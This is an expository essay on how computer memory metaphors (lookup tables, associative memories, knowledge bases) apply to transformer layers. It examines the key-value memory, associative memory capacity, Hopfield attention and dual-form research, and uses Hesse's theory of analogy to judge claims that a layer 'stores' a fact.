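# How computer memory metaphors shape and distort claims about what neural networks store

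## Transformer layers and the three memory metaphors

A memory metaphor describes a trained neural network in terms borrowed from computer memory. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of such networks, often call a layer of a language model a lookup table or an associative memory, or call the whole model a knowledge base. These descriptions easily lead to claims like "this fact is stored in layer 6". To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know what a layer computes and how lookup tables, associative memories and knowledge bases work in computers.

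Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Given a stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each item in a fixed vocabulary comes next. A chatbot produces its answers by repeating that step.

### One prompt through the network

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) opens with the Space Needle, an observation tower in Seattle, as its example of a fact that a language model can complete. Later papers have continued to use the example. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" through GPT-J, an open model with six billion adjustable numbers and 28 layers.

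Before the network receives the text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here it produces nine: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, the, city, of. Researchers looking for a fact about the Space Needle often examine "le", the second piece of "Needle", because it is the last token of the name.

Each token has an identifying number, which picks out one row of a large table of vectors (lists of numbers). This row, called an embedding, is the model's starting representation of the token. This step is literally a table lookup.

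From here on, each of the nine positions carries a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. What people call "layer 6" is really a block with two parts, an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and both add to the stream. Meng and colleagues write the rule like this:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here *h* is the stream at token position *i* after block *l*, *a* is attention's contribution and *m* is the feed-forward layer's. In GPT-J, the final vector at each position is the sum of 57 vectors: the embedding, 28 attention outputs and 28 feed-forward outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes layers as "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it. A layer reads by multiplying the stream by a matrix and writes by adding its result back in. It cannot overwrite what an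 earlier layer added, but it can cancel it by adding the negative.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions. It then adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. For instance, at "le", which on its own is only a word fragment, a head can bring in information from "Space" and "Need".

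In GPT-style models, each position can draw only on itself and the positions before it. The vectors at "le", the last token of "Space Needle", are therefore the same whether the prompt continues "is in the city of" or "opened in the year". Whatever the network computes there about the Space Needle can't depend on which fact the prompt asks for. Only the final position, "of" in the first prompt, can draw on the whole prompt.

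The feed-forward layer, often called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) in papers, processes each position separately and moves nothing between them. It consists of two weight matrices with a non-linear function in between. The first matrix turns the stream vector into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long according to Elhage and colleagues. The non-linear function then acts on each number in the list. ReLU, the simplest common choice, sets negative numbers to zero. The second matrix turns the list back into a vector of the stream's size.

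Each number in that longer list belongs to one neuron. A neuron has a set of input weights, which determine how strongly it responds to a given stream vector, and a set of output weights, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its response. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call the input weights a key and the output weights a value. The model they studied has 16 layers, a stream of 1,024 numbers and 4,096 neurons per layer, or 65,536 neurons in all. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still defines a neuron as one key vector and one value vector, and treats this as standard background. Attention heads also have "keys" and "values", but these are different things. From here on, both words refer to the feed-forward layer.

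Feed-forward layers also hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters by Geva and colleagues' count, and attention layers hold about a third. That is one reason people searching for stored knowledge tend to start with the feed-forward layers.

After the last block, the network multiplies the final vector at "of" by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In Hase and colleagues' run, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923.

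### Weights and activations

The numbers in the matrices are the model's weights. They start out random, and during training an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that makes the actual next token of some training text more probable. No step of this procedure writes a fact to an address. After training, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains or edits the model further, and they are the same for every prompt.

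Activations are the numbers the network computes from those weights for a particular prompt, so they change from prompt to prompt. They include the stream vectors, the attention proportions, and each neuron's response. The Space Needle prompt has nine tokens and the network has 28 blocks, which gives 252 stream vectors, not counting the embeddings.

People use "memory" for both weights and activations, which causes some confusion. When Sawant and Krejčí (2026) call the residual stream a "shared memory" in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, they are referring to activations, a kind of scratch space for the current prompt. In *Memory in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) try to separate the uses. They call what the weights hold "parametric" memory and what the network forms while processing a prompt "contextual" memory. They add "external" memory for documents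 that a system fetches, as when a chatbot runs a web search. External memory is often literally a database, but the metaphors at issue here concern parametric memory.

A claim that a model stores a fact is a claim about its weights, but a researcher watching the model answer observes its activations. Meng and colleagues therefore first intervene on activations to find out which ones matter for an answer, and then change weights to test an idea about storage. Finding which activations matter does not settle what the weights store without further argument.

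### Writing a fact as subject, relation and object

Experimenters need facts in a standard form, usually a triple of subject, relation and object, written (*s*, *r*, *o*). The example becomes (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the experimenter checks whether the model supplies the object.

Triples come from knowledge bases such as Wikidata, a public database of facts that volunteers maintain. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned triples into test sentences with handwritten templates. For the relation "place of birth" the template was "[S] was born in [O]", so (Dante, born-in, Florence) became "Dante was born in" followed by a blank. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it can predict the missing object. This definition concerns only behaviour, so a model could satisfy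 it with any internal arrangement.

The same notation lets researchers vary one part of a fact and keep the rest fixed. Hase and colleagues list the variants that editing experiments use. A paraphrase keeps the subject and rewords the relation ("is situated in" for "is located in"). A neighbouring subject is a similar subject that shares the same relation and object, as Marseille does with Paris, since both are in France. A false object is the answer that the experimenter wants the model to give after its weights are changed. Meng and colleagues illustrate their editing method by making a model give Paris as the location of the Space Needle.

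The triple is a line in the experimenter's dataset and already looks like a row in a database, but this doesn't show that anything in the network has the same structure.

### Three kinds of computer memory

A **lookup table** is a list of inputs paired with outputs. Programmers use one to avoid a calculation. For example, a program can store a list of angles with their sines and fetch the sine it needs instead of working it out each time. The table returns only what somebody entered, so if it lists 30 degrees and 31 degrees, it has nothing for 30.5 unless the programmer adds a separate rule for filling gaps. A mistake in one entry doesn't affect the others.

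In the debate about language models, people mostly apply the look-up table metaphor to the whole network. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) describes critics who have argued or assumed that these models are little more than "stochastic look-up tables", where "stochastic" means that chance plays a part in the output. Yetman argues against them and contrasts table look-up with processing that uses internal stand-ins for features of the world. Other researchers use "look-up table" more narrowly, for feed-forward layers that turn a name into information about the person or thing named.

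An **associative memory**, also called a content-addressable memory, finds data by its content. Ordinary computer memory finds data by its address, such as slot 4,017. In an associative memory, the processor supplies a piece of data, and the hardware compares it with every entry at once and returns the location of any match. Network switches use this hardware to decide where to send traffic. When a packet arrives, the switch looks up the packet's destination address in the memory to find which port to use.

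The switch's memory keeps its entries in separate cells, but the version that matters for neural networks stores them all in the same numbers. In 1972 Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each described a memory of this kind, which adds many key-value pairs together into a single matrix. Multiplying the matrix by a key returns, more or less exactly, the value that was stored with it. A key similar to a stored one retrieves a similar value.

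Researchers apply this metaphor to feed-forward layers, but they disagree about the details. Geva and colleagues treat each neuron as one memory cell with its own key and value. Meng and colleagues treat only the second matrix as the memory, and the whole pattern of neuron responses that reaches it as the key. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) still use the metaphor, and write in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* that "a Transformer MLP is naturally a Hebbian memory". The term "Hebbian" comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that a connection between two nerve cells strengthens when one repeatedly helps to fire the other.

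A **knowledge base**, finally, is a database of facts in which every query about a fact draws on the same entry. Suppose a table of landmarks has a row that pairs "Space Needle" with "Seattle". That row supplies the answer both to where the Space Needle is and to which landmarks are in Seattle, so changing "Seattle" to "Paris" changes both answers. Database designers arrange tables to hold each fact once because a database that stores an employee's address in five places will contradict itself if someone updates only four.

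Petroni and colleagues asked in their title whether language models could serve as knowledge bases. They meant the model as a whole, and they saw practical advantages in not having to design a schema or label data by hand, and in letting users ask about relations that no designer foresaw.

The lookup table, the knowledge base and the memory in a network switch all contain records, which are discrete items that a program can find, read, change or delete without affecting the others. A matrix of summed pairs contains no such records, because every pair contributes to the same numbers. Two researchers can therefore both say that a layer "stores" a fact and mean different things.

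### What "stored" might mean

In the 0.923 example, the word "Seattle" does not occur in the prompt and GPT-J had no access to documents, so something in its weights must have made "Seattle" the likely continuation. It is hard to deny that the model stores the fact in this minimal sense.

"This fact is stored in layer 6" is a much stronger claim. (Meng and colleagues' editing method changes GPT-J at layer 6 by default.) The claim suggests that one part of the network contains the fact and the other parts don't. Depending on which kind of memory the speaker has in mind, it may also suggest that an engineer could remove the fact without changing neighbouring facts, or that a differently worded question would retrieve it from the same place.

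Explanations of how models recall facts often switch between the minimal sense and the fuller one without telling the reader. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Golden Gate Bridge as an example. When a feature for the bridge becomes strongly active inside a feed-forward layer, the layer's second matrix "can recall associated facts": that the bridge is in San Francisco, that it opened in 1937, and that Joseph Strauss designed it. Multiplying by the second matrix is part of the transformer architecture and happens on every prompt, but the claim that the result contains three separate facts is an interpretation that needs its own evidence. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) build feed-forward layers that hold chosen facts, but they write that in ordinary trained models "the mechanisms behind fact storage are still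 unclear".

The difference has practical and philosophical consequences. Hase and colleagues list correcting factual errors and keeping a model up to date among the uses of editing, and an engineer who attempts either would want to know whether there is a record to edit. For Yetman, whether a model runs on table look-up bears on whether it can have beliefs, concepts or knowledge at all. In both cases, the question is how much of the claim that a model "stores" a fact researchers have shown, and how much the word "stores" only suggests.

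## What the equations for key-value and associative memory show

The case for calling a feed-forward layer a memory rests first on two formulas that look almost the same. Geva and colleagues write the layer as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)V$$

and compare it with a neural memory, a component that other researchers had designed in 2015 to give networks an explicit store:

$$\mathrm{MN}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(xK^\top)V$$

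In both, *x* is the input, which for a transformer is the stream vector at one position. *K* is a matrix with one key per row, and *V* is a matrix with one value per row. Multiplying *x* by the transposed *K* gives the dot product of *x* with every key: multiply matching entries, then add up the results. The dot product is large when *x* and the key point in similar directions. The function *f* is the non-linearity, ReLU in the model that Geva and colleagues studied, and it turns the dot products into one coefficient per neuron. Multiplying by *V* then scales each value by its coefficient and adds them all together. (Both formulas leave out some constant terms.)

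The only difference is that the neural memory has softmax where the layer has *f*. Softmax makes the coefficients sum to one, so increasing one reduces the others. If one key matches far better than the rest, the output is close to that key's value alone. When *f* is ReLU, each coefficient depends only on its own key, so the same input can strongly activate a thousand neurons or none.

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) traces the comparison to an appendix in an early version of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The comparison holds for any *K* and *V*, including the random numbers a network starts with before training. The formula therefore can't show what a trained layer contains, and Geva and colleagues ran experiments to find out.

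### What the keys and values contained

Their model was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They picked ten keys at random from each of its 16 layers, 160 in all. For each key, they ran every opening stretch of every training sentence through the model ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 that produced the highest coefficients. A graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25.

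The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. These patterns covered 65 to 80 per cent of the texts. One key in the first layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes". A key in layer 13 responded to time ranges, and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Most patterns up to layer 9 were superficial, such as a shared last word, and those from layer 10 onward were more often shared topics.

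The patterns that Geva and colleagues print are kinds of text, not single facts like the location of the Space Needle. Their method also makes some pattern likely, because 25 texts chosen for their large dot product with one vector will tend to resemble each other in the model's representation, whichever vector it is. Geva and colleagues argue that sentences drawn at random would rarely share a pattern, but a harder test would have been to give the annotators the top 25 texts for a random direction.

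"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tests the values by multiplying each one by the model's output matrix, which produces a ranking of the vocabulary. It then compares the top-ranked token with the token that came next in the key's strongest example. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the agreement rose, to a maximum of 3.5 per cent. Chance would give 0.0004 per cent, so keys and values in the upper layers are clearly related, but in more than 96 per cent of cases the top-ranked token did not match. The near-zero result for lower layers is harder to interpret, because those layers may represent tokens in a way that the output matrix doesn't decode.

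The best matches were stock phrases. One value in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word in 92 per cent of its key's top 50 examples, such as "in large part". For another value, the top token was "line", as in "ship of the line", and the figure was 84 per cent.

Two further measurements are hard to reconcile with the idea that a layer works as a lookup table. On 4,000 stretches of text from outside the training set, between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's 4,096 neurons had a non-zero coefficient, so roughly 400 to 2,000 entries contributed to a single output. A lookup table can return only what its entries contain, but in every layer, in at least 68 per cent of the examples, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its 4,096 values.

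The lookup reading best fits the remaining cases, where at least one value agreed with the layer's output. In 60 per cent of them the token was a very common word such as "the" or "of", and in 43 per cent the text had fewer than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may have "cached" very common patterns in single neurons. That is plausible, but caching common patterns is very different from storing facts about landmarks.

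The blending continues from layer to layer. The stream's top candidate before a feed-forward layer was usually the model's final prediction. When the layer did change the top candidate, the new one was rarely the layer's own top candidate and more often a third token.

### Adding pairs into one matrix

Blending is normal behaviour for the kind of memory that Kohonen and Anderson described in 1972. To store a pair in such a memory, take the outer product of value and key, a table in which row *i*, column *j* holds entry *i* of the value times entry *j* of the key. To store many pairs, add the tables. With keys and values as columns of numbers, the memory is

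$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

and reading it with one of the stored keys gives

$$Wk_j = (k_j^\top k_j)\,v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i^\top k_j)\,v_i$$

The first term is the value that belongs to the key. The second, which Kohonen (1972) called crosstalk in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, is the sum of all the other values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the one in use. If all the keys are at right angles to each other, the crosstalk is zero and recall is perfect, but a space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* such keys.

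Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, reached the same mathematics starting from neuroscience. He assumed that a connection between two nerve cells changes in proportion to the product of their activities. In his model the stored traces "add together in storage, they are not separated", and reading one returns it along with an amount of noise that he could calculate.

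A small example shows the effect. Suppose an engineer stores two landmarks in two dimensions. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0) and the Eiffel Tower has the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. The value for Seattle is (1, 0) and the value for Paris is (0, 1). The memory is then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

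Reading the memory with the Space Needle's key returns (1, 0.6), which is all of Seattle plus 0.6 of Paris. The Eiffel Tower's key returns (0.6, 1). Someone who looks only at the larger number gets the right city both times but misses the crosstalk, which is the 0.6 from the other city.

It shows up elsewhere, though. The key (0.8, 0.6), which the engineer never stored, returns (0.8, 0.96), so the memory answers "Paris" for an unknown landmark where a lookup table would have nothing. Deletion misbehaves as well. If the engineer subtracts the Eiffel Tower's table, its key returns (0.6, 0), and the memory now places the tower in Seattle. The reading for the Space Needle changes too, from (1, 0.6) to (1, 0). Neither pair was a record. (ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, adds a single outer product to a layer and chooses it to disturb other keys as little as possible.)

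Kohonen saw this lack of separation as an advantage. In one simulation, he stored two patterns of 140 elements each, using 4,000 randomly placed connections instead of the 19,600 entries of a complete matrix. The memory still reconstructed most of each pattern from a fragment. No single connection held a particular pattern, because the information was spread across many connections.

### How many pairs fit

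A matrix can hold many more than *d* pairs if crosstalk is acceptable whenever the right answer still scores highest. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that a *d*-by-*d* matrix can hold *N* associations when *d*² exceeds *N* by a factor that grows only as a power of log *N*. Apart from that factor, this is about one association per weight. They used the plain sum of outer products from 1972.

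The theorem assumes that the keys and answer vectors are random directions and that no two inputs share an answer. It also assumes that the reader chooses the highest-scoring answer from a fixed vocabulary, whereas older theories required the memory to reproduce the stored pattern exactly. Even under these assumptions, the result holds with high probability, not for every draw of the vectors. If inputs can share answers, the capacity of a single matrix may be as low as *d*.

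In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the exact threshold for a closely related set-up, in which the entries of the vectors follow a normal distribution. For large *d*, some matrix retrieves all *n* pairs correctly if *d*² is above 2*n* log *n*, and no matrix does if *d*² is below it.

Their informal derivation explains the logarithm. The right answer scores about 1. Each wrong answer has a random score of typical size √*n*/*d*, and the largest of *n* such scores is about √(2 log *n*) times bigger. Retrieval starts to fail when the largest wrong score reaches 1. With 1,024 dimensions, the stream size in Geva and colleagues' model, the formula gives a limit in the tens of thousands, compared with 1,024 for keys at right angles. Beyond the limit, the right answer can still rank near the top. Barnfield and colleagues point out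 that this may be enough if later layers refine the result.

Nichani and colleagues also prove that the capacity of a feed-forward layer with *m* neurons grows with *m* times *d*, and so again with the number of weights. Ordinary facts don't meet the condition that answers be distinct, since many landmarks are in the same city. Their result for a one-layer transformer containing this layer allows shared answers, provided the layer has at least about as many neurons as there are facts with the most common answer.

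These theorems show that a layer of this shape could hold a very large number of associations. They don't show that training produces such an arrangement, or that the associations have to be stored in the feed-forward layer. Nichani and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with no feed-forward layer can answer every question in an artificial fact-recall task by storing the facts in its attention matrices. The memory in their proofs is a sum of overlapping products, an instance of what interpretability researchers call superposition, although their paper opens by saying that language models "act as databases".

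### Attention as retrieval from the prompt

Attention has its own memory interpretation, which readers easily confuse with the one for feed-forward layers. It comes from the associative memory that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, in which each pattern is both key and value, so a damaged pattern can retrieve its complete version. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) gives the classical rules. Each pattern is a list of +1s and −1s, and the weight matrix *W* is the sum of each pattern's outer product with itself. The network repeatedly replaces its current state *q* with the signs of *Wq*, which lowers an "energy" of −½*q*ᵀ*Wq*, until the state stops changing, ideally at a stored pattern.

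Such a network holds few patterns, only about 0.138 per dimension if one tolerates small errors, according to Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*. They designed a version with a different energy, in which patterns can contain any real numbers and similarity counts exponentially. The update becomes

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi)$$

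where *X* has the stored patterns as its columns, ξ is the current state, and β controls how strongly the best match dominates.

This update performs the same scoring and averaging as an attention head. The state corresponds to the query, the vector that the head computes for the position whose output it is computing. The stored patterns correspond to the keys, the vectors that the head computes for the positions it can draw on. With β set to the usual scaling constant, the two formulas differ by one more matrix multiplication, which produces the attention values. Ramsauer and colleagues are therefore right that one step of attention is one step of retrieval in their network.

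But the stored patterns here are activations for the tokens of the current prompt. The equivalence therefore concerns contextual memory and doesn't support a claim like "this fact is stored in layer 6", which is about weights.

Even within the prompt, the equivalence doesn't mean that a head retrieves a single pattern. When several patterns are similar, the update settles on an average of them, which Ramsauer and colleagues call a metastable state. They prove that the number of retrievable patterns grows exponentially with the dimension, for random patterns that are well separated from each other. With the two sets of example values they give, their formula guarantees only about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and about 11 in 75.

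They then examined BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and counted how many tokens it took to make up 90 per cent of each head's attention. Most heads averaged over several tokens, and in the lower layers many spread their attention over more than half the text. The memory equation is equally accurate for a head that averages over nearly all the tokens and for one that picks out a single token.

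The exponential capacity doesn't carry over to feed-forward layers either. Ramsauer and colleagues do propose a layer whose stored patterns are learned weights, and it closely resembles the neural memory at the start of this section. But their theorems depend on softmax, which a transformer's feed-forward layer doesn't use.

### Every trained linear layer as a memory

Irie and colleagues show that any linear layer (a multiplication by a weight matrix) trained by gradient descent can be written as a key-value memory over its training data.

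The derivation is short. During training, an input *x*ₜ reaches the layer, and the training procedure works out an error signal *e*ₜ, which is the direction in which the layer's output should have moved, scaled by the step size. The resulting change to the matrix is the outer product of the two. After *T* training inputs the matrix is its random starting value plus all the changes:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t x_t^\top$$

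Multiplying a new input *x* by this matrix gives

$$Wx = W_0x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t^\top x)\,e_t$$

This has the same form as Kohonen's memory, with training inputs as the keys and error signals as the values. The layer's output is a sum of past error signals, each weighted by how much the new input resembles the corresponding training input. Irie and colleagues call this the dual form and credit the underlying result to work from 1964. The equation is exact for plain gradient descent. Adam, the kind of optimiser used to train most language models, rescales each weight separately, so the equation does not hold exactly.

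Using the dual form requires recording every input to every layer during training, and this was done for small networks. One learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 97 per cent accuracy. For each new image, the weights that its dot products gave to the training images were totalled for each digit. When the network was right, the digit with the largest total matched its answer in 75 per cent of cases at the first layer and 85 per cent at the last. Another network was a small language model of an older, recurrent type. For a sentence about a warship that began "Her principal", the training passages with the highest weights were also about warships and had a similar structure.

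Irie and colleagues conclude from the equation that nothing is "forgotten" in the dual form, because every training input remains in the sum. They illustrate this with a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and then on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97 to 45 per cent. They argue that the key-value pairs from the digits were still present, but that the pairs from the clothing pictures interfered with their retrieval.

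That account uses "present" loosely, because a sum doesn't preserve its terms. For example, 12 could be the sum of 5 and 7 or of 4 and 8. The middle layer of the digit network has 640,000 weights. Its dual form lists 384,000 pairs of 1,600 numbers each, so the list contains about 960 numbers for every weight. The list exists only because the experimenters kept a log, and Irie and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't be applied to a model that has already been trained. They call ordinary training "lossy compression", which seems a better description of what happens to the data.

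The same problem affects a proposal about brains. In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) suggest that the hippocampus holds keys and the neocortex holds values, and that people usually forget because retrieval fails, even though the memory survives. They cite evidence from psychology and neuroscience, including amnesia that lifts when patients or animals get the right reminder, but call the links to machine learning speculative.

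Their simulation repeats the two-task experiment, with zeros and ones as the first task and T-shirts and trousers as the second. Accuracy on the digits dropped from at least 99 per cent to about 9 per cent. They then multiplied all the digit pairs in the dual form by a constant greater than one, and the network could classify digits again without retraining. They present this as the reactivation of silent memories.

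The sum of the digit pairs, however, is exactly the change that the first round of training made to the weights. Multiplying it by a constant adds more of that change back in, which requires either the log or copies of the weights from before and after the first task. An experimenter can't tell from the final weights alone which part came from digits. The simulation shows that someone can recover old learning if they have kept a record of it elsewhere. It doesn't help much in judging whether the evidence about human forgetting supports the theory.

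### Why the form cannot show that a layer holds facts

The dual form applies to feed-forward layers, digit classifiers, recurrent networks and the matrices inside attention. It would also apply to a layer that had learned to double its input. Such a layer works on numbers that weren't in its training data, so we wouldn't say it has memorised a table of doubles. Gradient descent would still have built its matrix from error signals and training inputs. The same identity holds for a layer that follows a rule and a layer that has memorised a list, so it can't be evidence that a given layer does one or the other.

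In the dual form, the value in each key-value pair is an error signal, a correction to the layer's output at one moment in training. The equation does not require a pair to correspond to a fact such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). A fact might depend on thousands of corrections from different texts, each of which might also affect thousands of other facts.

Nor is the list of pairs unique, as Irie and colleagues note. The matrix in the landmark example came from the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), but it is also the sum of two quite different pairs:

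$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On this second reading, the keys are at right angles, so there is no crosstalk. The Space Needle's key has a value that mixes the two cities. Someone who has only the matrix can't tell which pairs the engineer stored.

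Geva and colleagues and Meng and colleagues can disagree about what counts as a key without either group making a mathematical mistake, because they split the same matrix in different ways. Evidence that one of these splits matches the facts a model has learned has to come from the model's behaviour, since all of them are algebraically valid.

### What the form is good for

Researchers who use the memory form can accept all of this and still defend it. A description that fits every layer can be useful, just as coordinates are useful even though every point on a map has them. Their defense depends on the tools and theory that the memory form has produced.

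One use of the key-value description is to give interpretability researchers units to examine. Many now prefer to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the feed-forward layer's own keys and values do almost as well, and these need no extra training. But calling a neuron interpretable is a weaker claim than saying it stores a fact. A person may be able to describe what makes a neuron respond, as Geva and colleagues' annotators did, even if the neuron doesn't record anything.

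The theoretical uses are more impressive. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, list six earlier studies that rely on associative memory, on subjects from knowledge editing to how performance scales with size. They examine how a two-layer transformer weighs a pattern in the prompt against what it learned in training. They write down a feed-forward layer in which each key is the embedding of one token and its value holds the log-probabilities of every possible next token.

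In this construction the feed-forward layer really is a key-value memory, and Wang and Sato can calculate its effect on the output exactly. The stored knowledge can lower a token's score but never raise it, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. But the layer has this structure because they chose its weights, so it models what a trained network might do without showing whether one does it.

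Nichani and colleagues analysed a simplified attention model as it trained on artificial facts. They proved that it passes through a stage in which its answer depends on the relation but not on the subject. If asked for the capital of a particular country, a model at this stage would name some capital, most likely a common one, whatever the country. They call this the "hallucination" stage. The database analogy alone would give no reason to expect it.

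Nichani and colleagues also point to earlier experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, in which the number of facts that trained transformers could store grew in proportion to their number of parameters. An associative memory would show the same linear growth. But Nichani and colleagues prove that no storage method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors, so any efficient method would show it too. The experiments are good evidence that transformers store facts efficiently, but they are no better evidence for associative memory than for any other efficient method.

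## Drawing testable predictions from a memory metaphor

The key-value form fits every feed-forward layer, so calling a layer a memory is informative only if the speaker also means something that could be false. In 1963, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse described a way to find these further claims. She divided an analogy into known similarities, known differences, and points not yet known to be either.

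### Hesse's three parts of an analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains Hesse's terms with the example of a gas pictured as a crowd of billiard balls. The positive analogy contains the properties that molecules and billiard balls share, such as mass. The negative analogy contains the properties that they don't share, such as the balls' colours. The neutral analogy contains the properties that nobody can yet place in either group, such as the cross-section, which is roughly the size of the target that a ball or a molecule presents in a collision.

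New predictions come from the neutral part of the analogy. In a passage reproduced in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*, Hesse wrote that a main function of an analogy is "to suggest extensions of the theory by considering extensions of the analogy". Experiments then test whether each neutral property holds for the system being modeled. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Niels Bohr's model of the atom as an example. The model did well for hydrogen, which has one electron, but its neutral properties turned out to be false of atoms with more electrons.

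For a feed-forward layer, the positive analogy includes the key-value arithmetic, and the negative analogy includes the training procedure, which never writes a fact to an address. The neutral analogy includes most of what people want to know, such as whether a fact has a location or whether an engineer can delete it.

Pointing to similarities may not settle these questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example. "Has the same colour as" for swans and "is congruent with" for line segments obey the same logical rules. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do too. Hesse therefore required a causal connection between the known similarities and the property to be inferred.

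Claims about editing often lack a connection between the observed resemblance and the prediction drawn from it. A database administrator can change one row without changing the others because the database stores each row separately. A language model may answer factual questions correctly, as a database does, but that doesn't show whether it stores each fact separately.

According to the encyclopedia, Hesse's condition is too strict, partly because it would rule out analogies in mathematics. Two systems that obey the same equation share whatever follows from it. For example, the law for current in a wire has the same form as the law for an ideal fluid in a pipe, so doubling the resistance halves the flow in both. But the equation doesn't describe what happens when either one is cut, so the analogy can fail there, and a cut wire doesn't spill electricity the way a cut pipe spills water. Similarly,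 a neural network that obeys the equation for an associative memory will have crosstalk, but it need not contain records.

An analogy can still lead to a prediction worth testing. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory. He suspected that pointed metal would attract lightning as it did laboratory electricity, and he called for an experiment to find out.

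An analogy can lead researchers to collect only the kind of data it suggests. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating fork. Quantum theory later explained that light in an entirely different way. Tests built from subject–relation–object triples carry a similar risk. They can show whether a model handles facts in this form as a database would, but they will miss any knowledge that can't be written as a triple.

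### Names that assume the answer

Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that programmers give to parts of a program because of what they hope those parts do. He advised calling the main loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. Paine (2009), in a review also called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, notes that McDermott spent three pages on "is a", a label for links between concepts. The relation in a triple is the same kind of label.

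Interpretability researchers usually name a part of a network after an experiment on it, as with "memory", "value" and "knowledge neuron", whereas McDermott's programmers used names like UNDERSTAND for what they wanted a part to do. But the researchers' name often implies more than the experiment tested. Suppose a researcher silences a neuron and the probability of "Seattle" falls. Calling it a knowledge neuron implies that it contains the knowledge, which the experiment didn't test. *Darkness Visible* (2026) illustrates the difference with a highway sign, which can send many drivers the wrong way if it is changed but doesn't store their destinations.

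Older names have caused similar problems, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). Biological neurons are objects that scientists can measure and manipulate, and the shared name led people to treat artificial neurons as objects too. "Vector" came from physics, where each number in a position vector has its own meaning, such as height or depth. Early interpretability researchers assumed that each number inside a language model did too.

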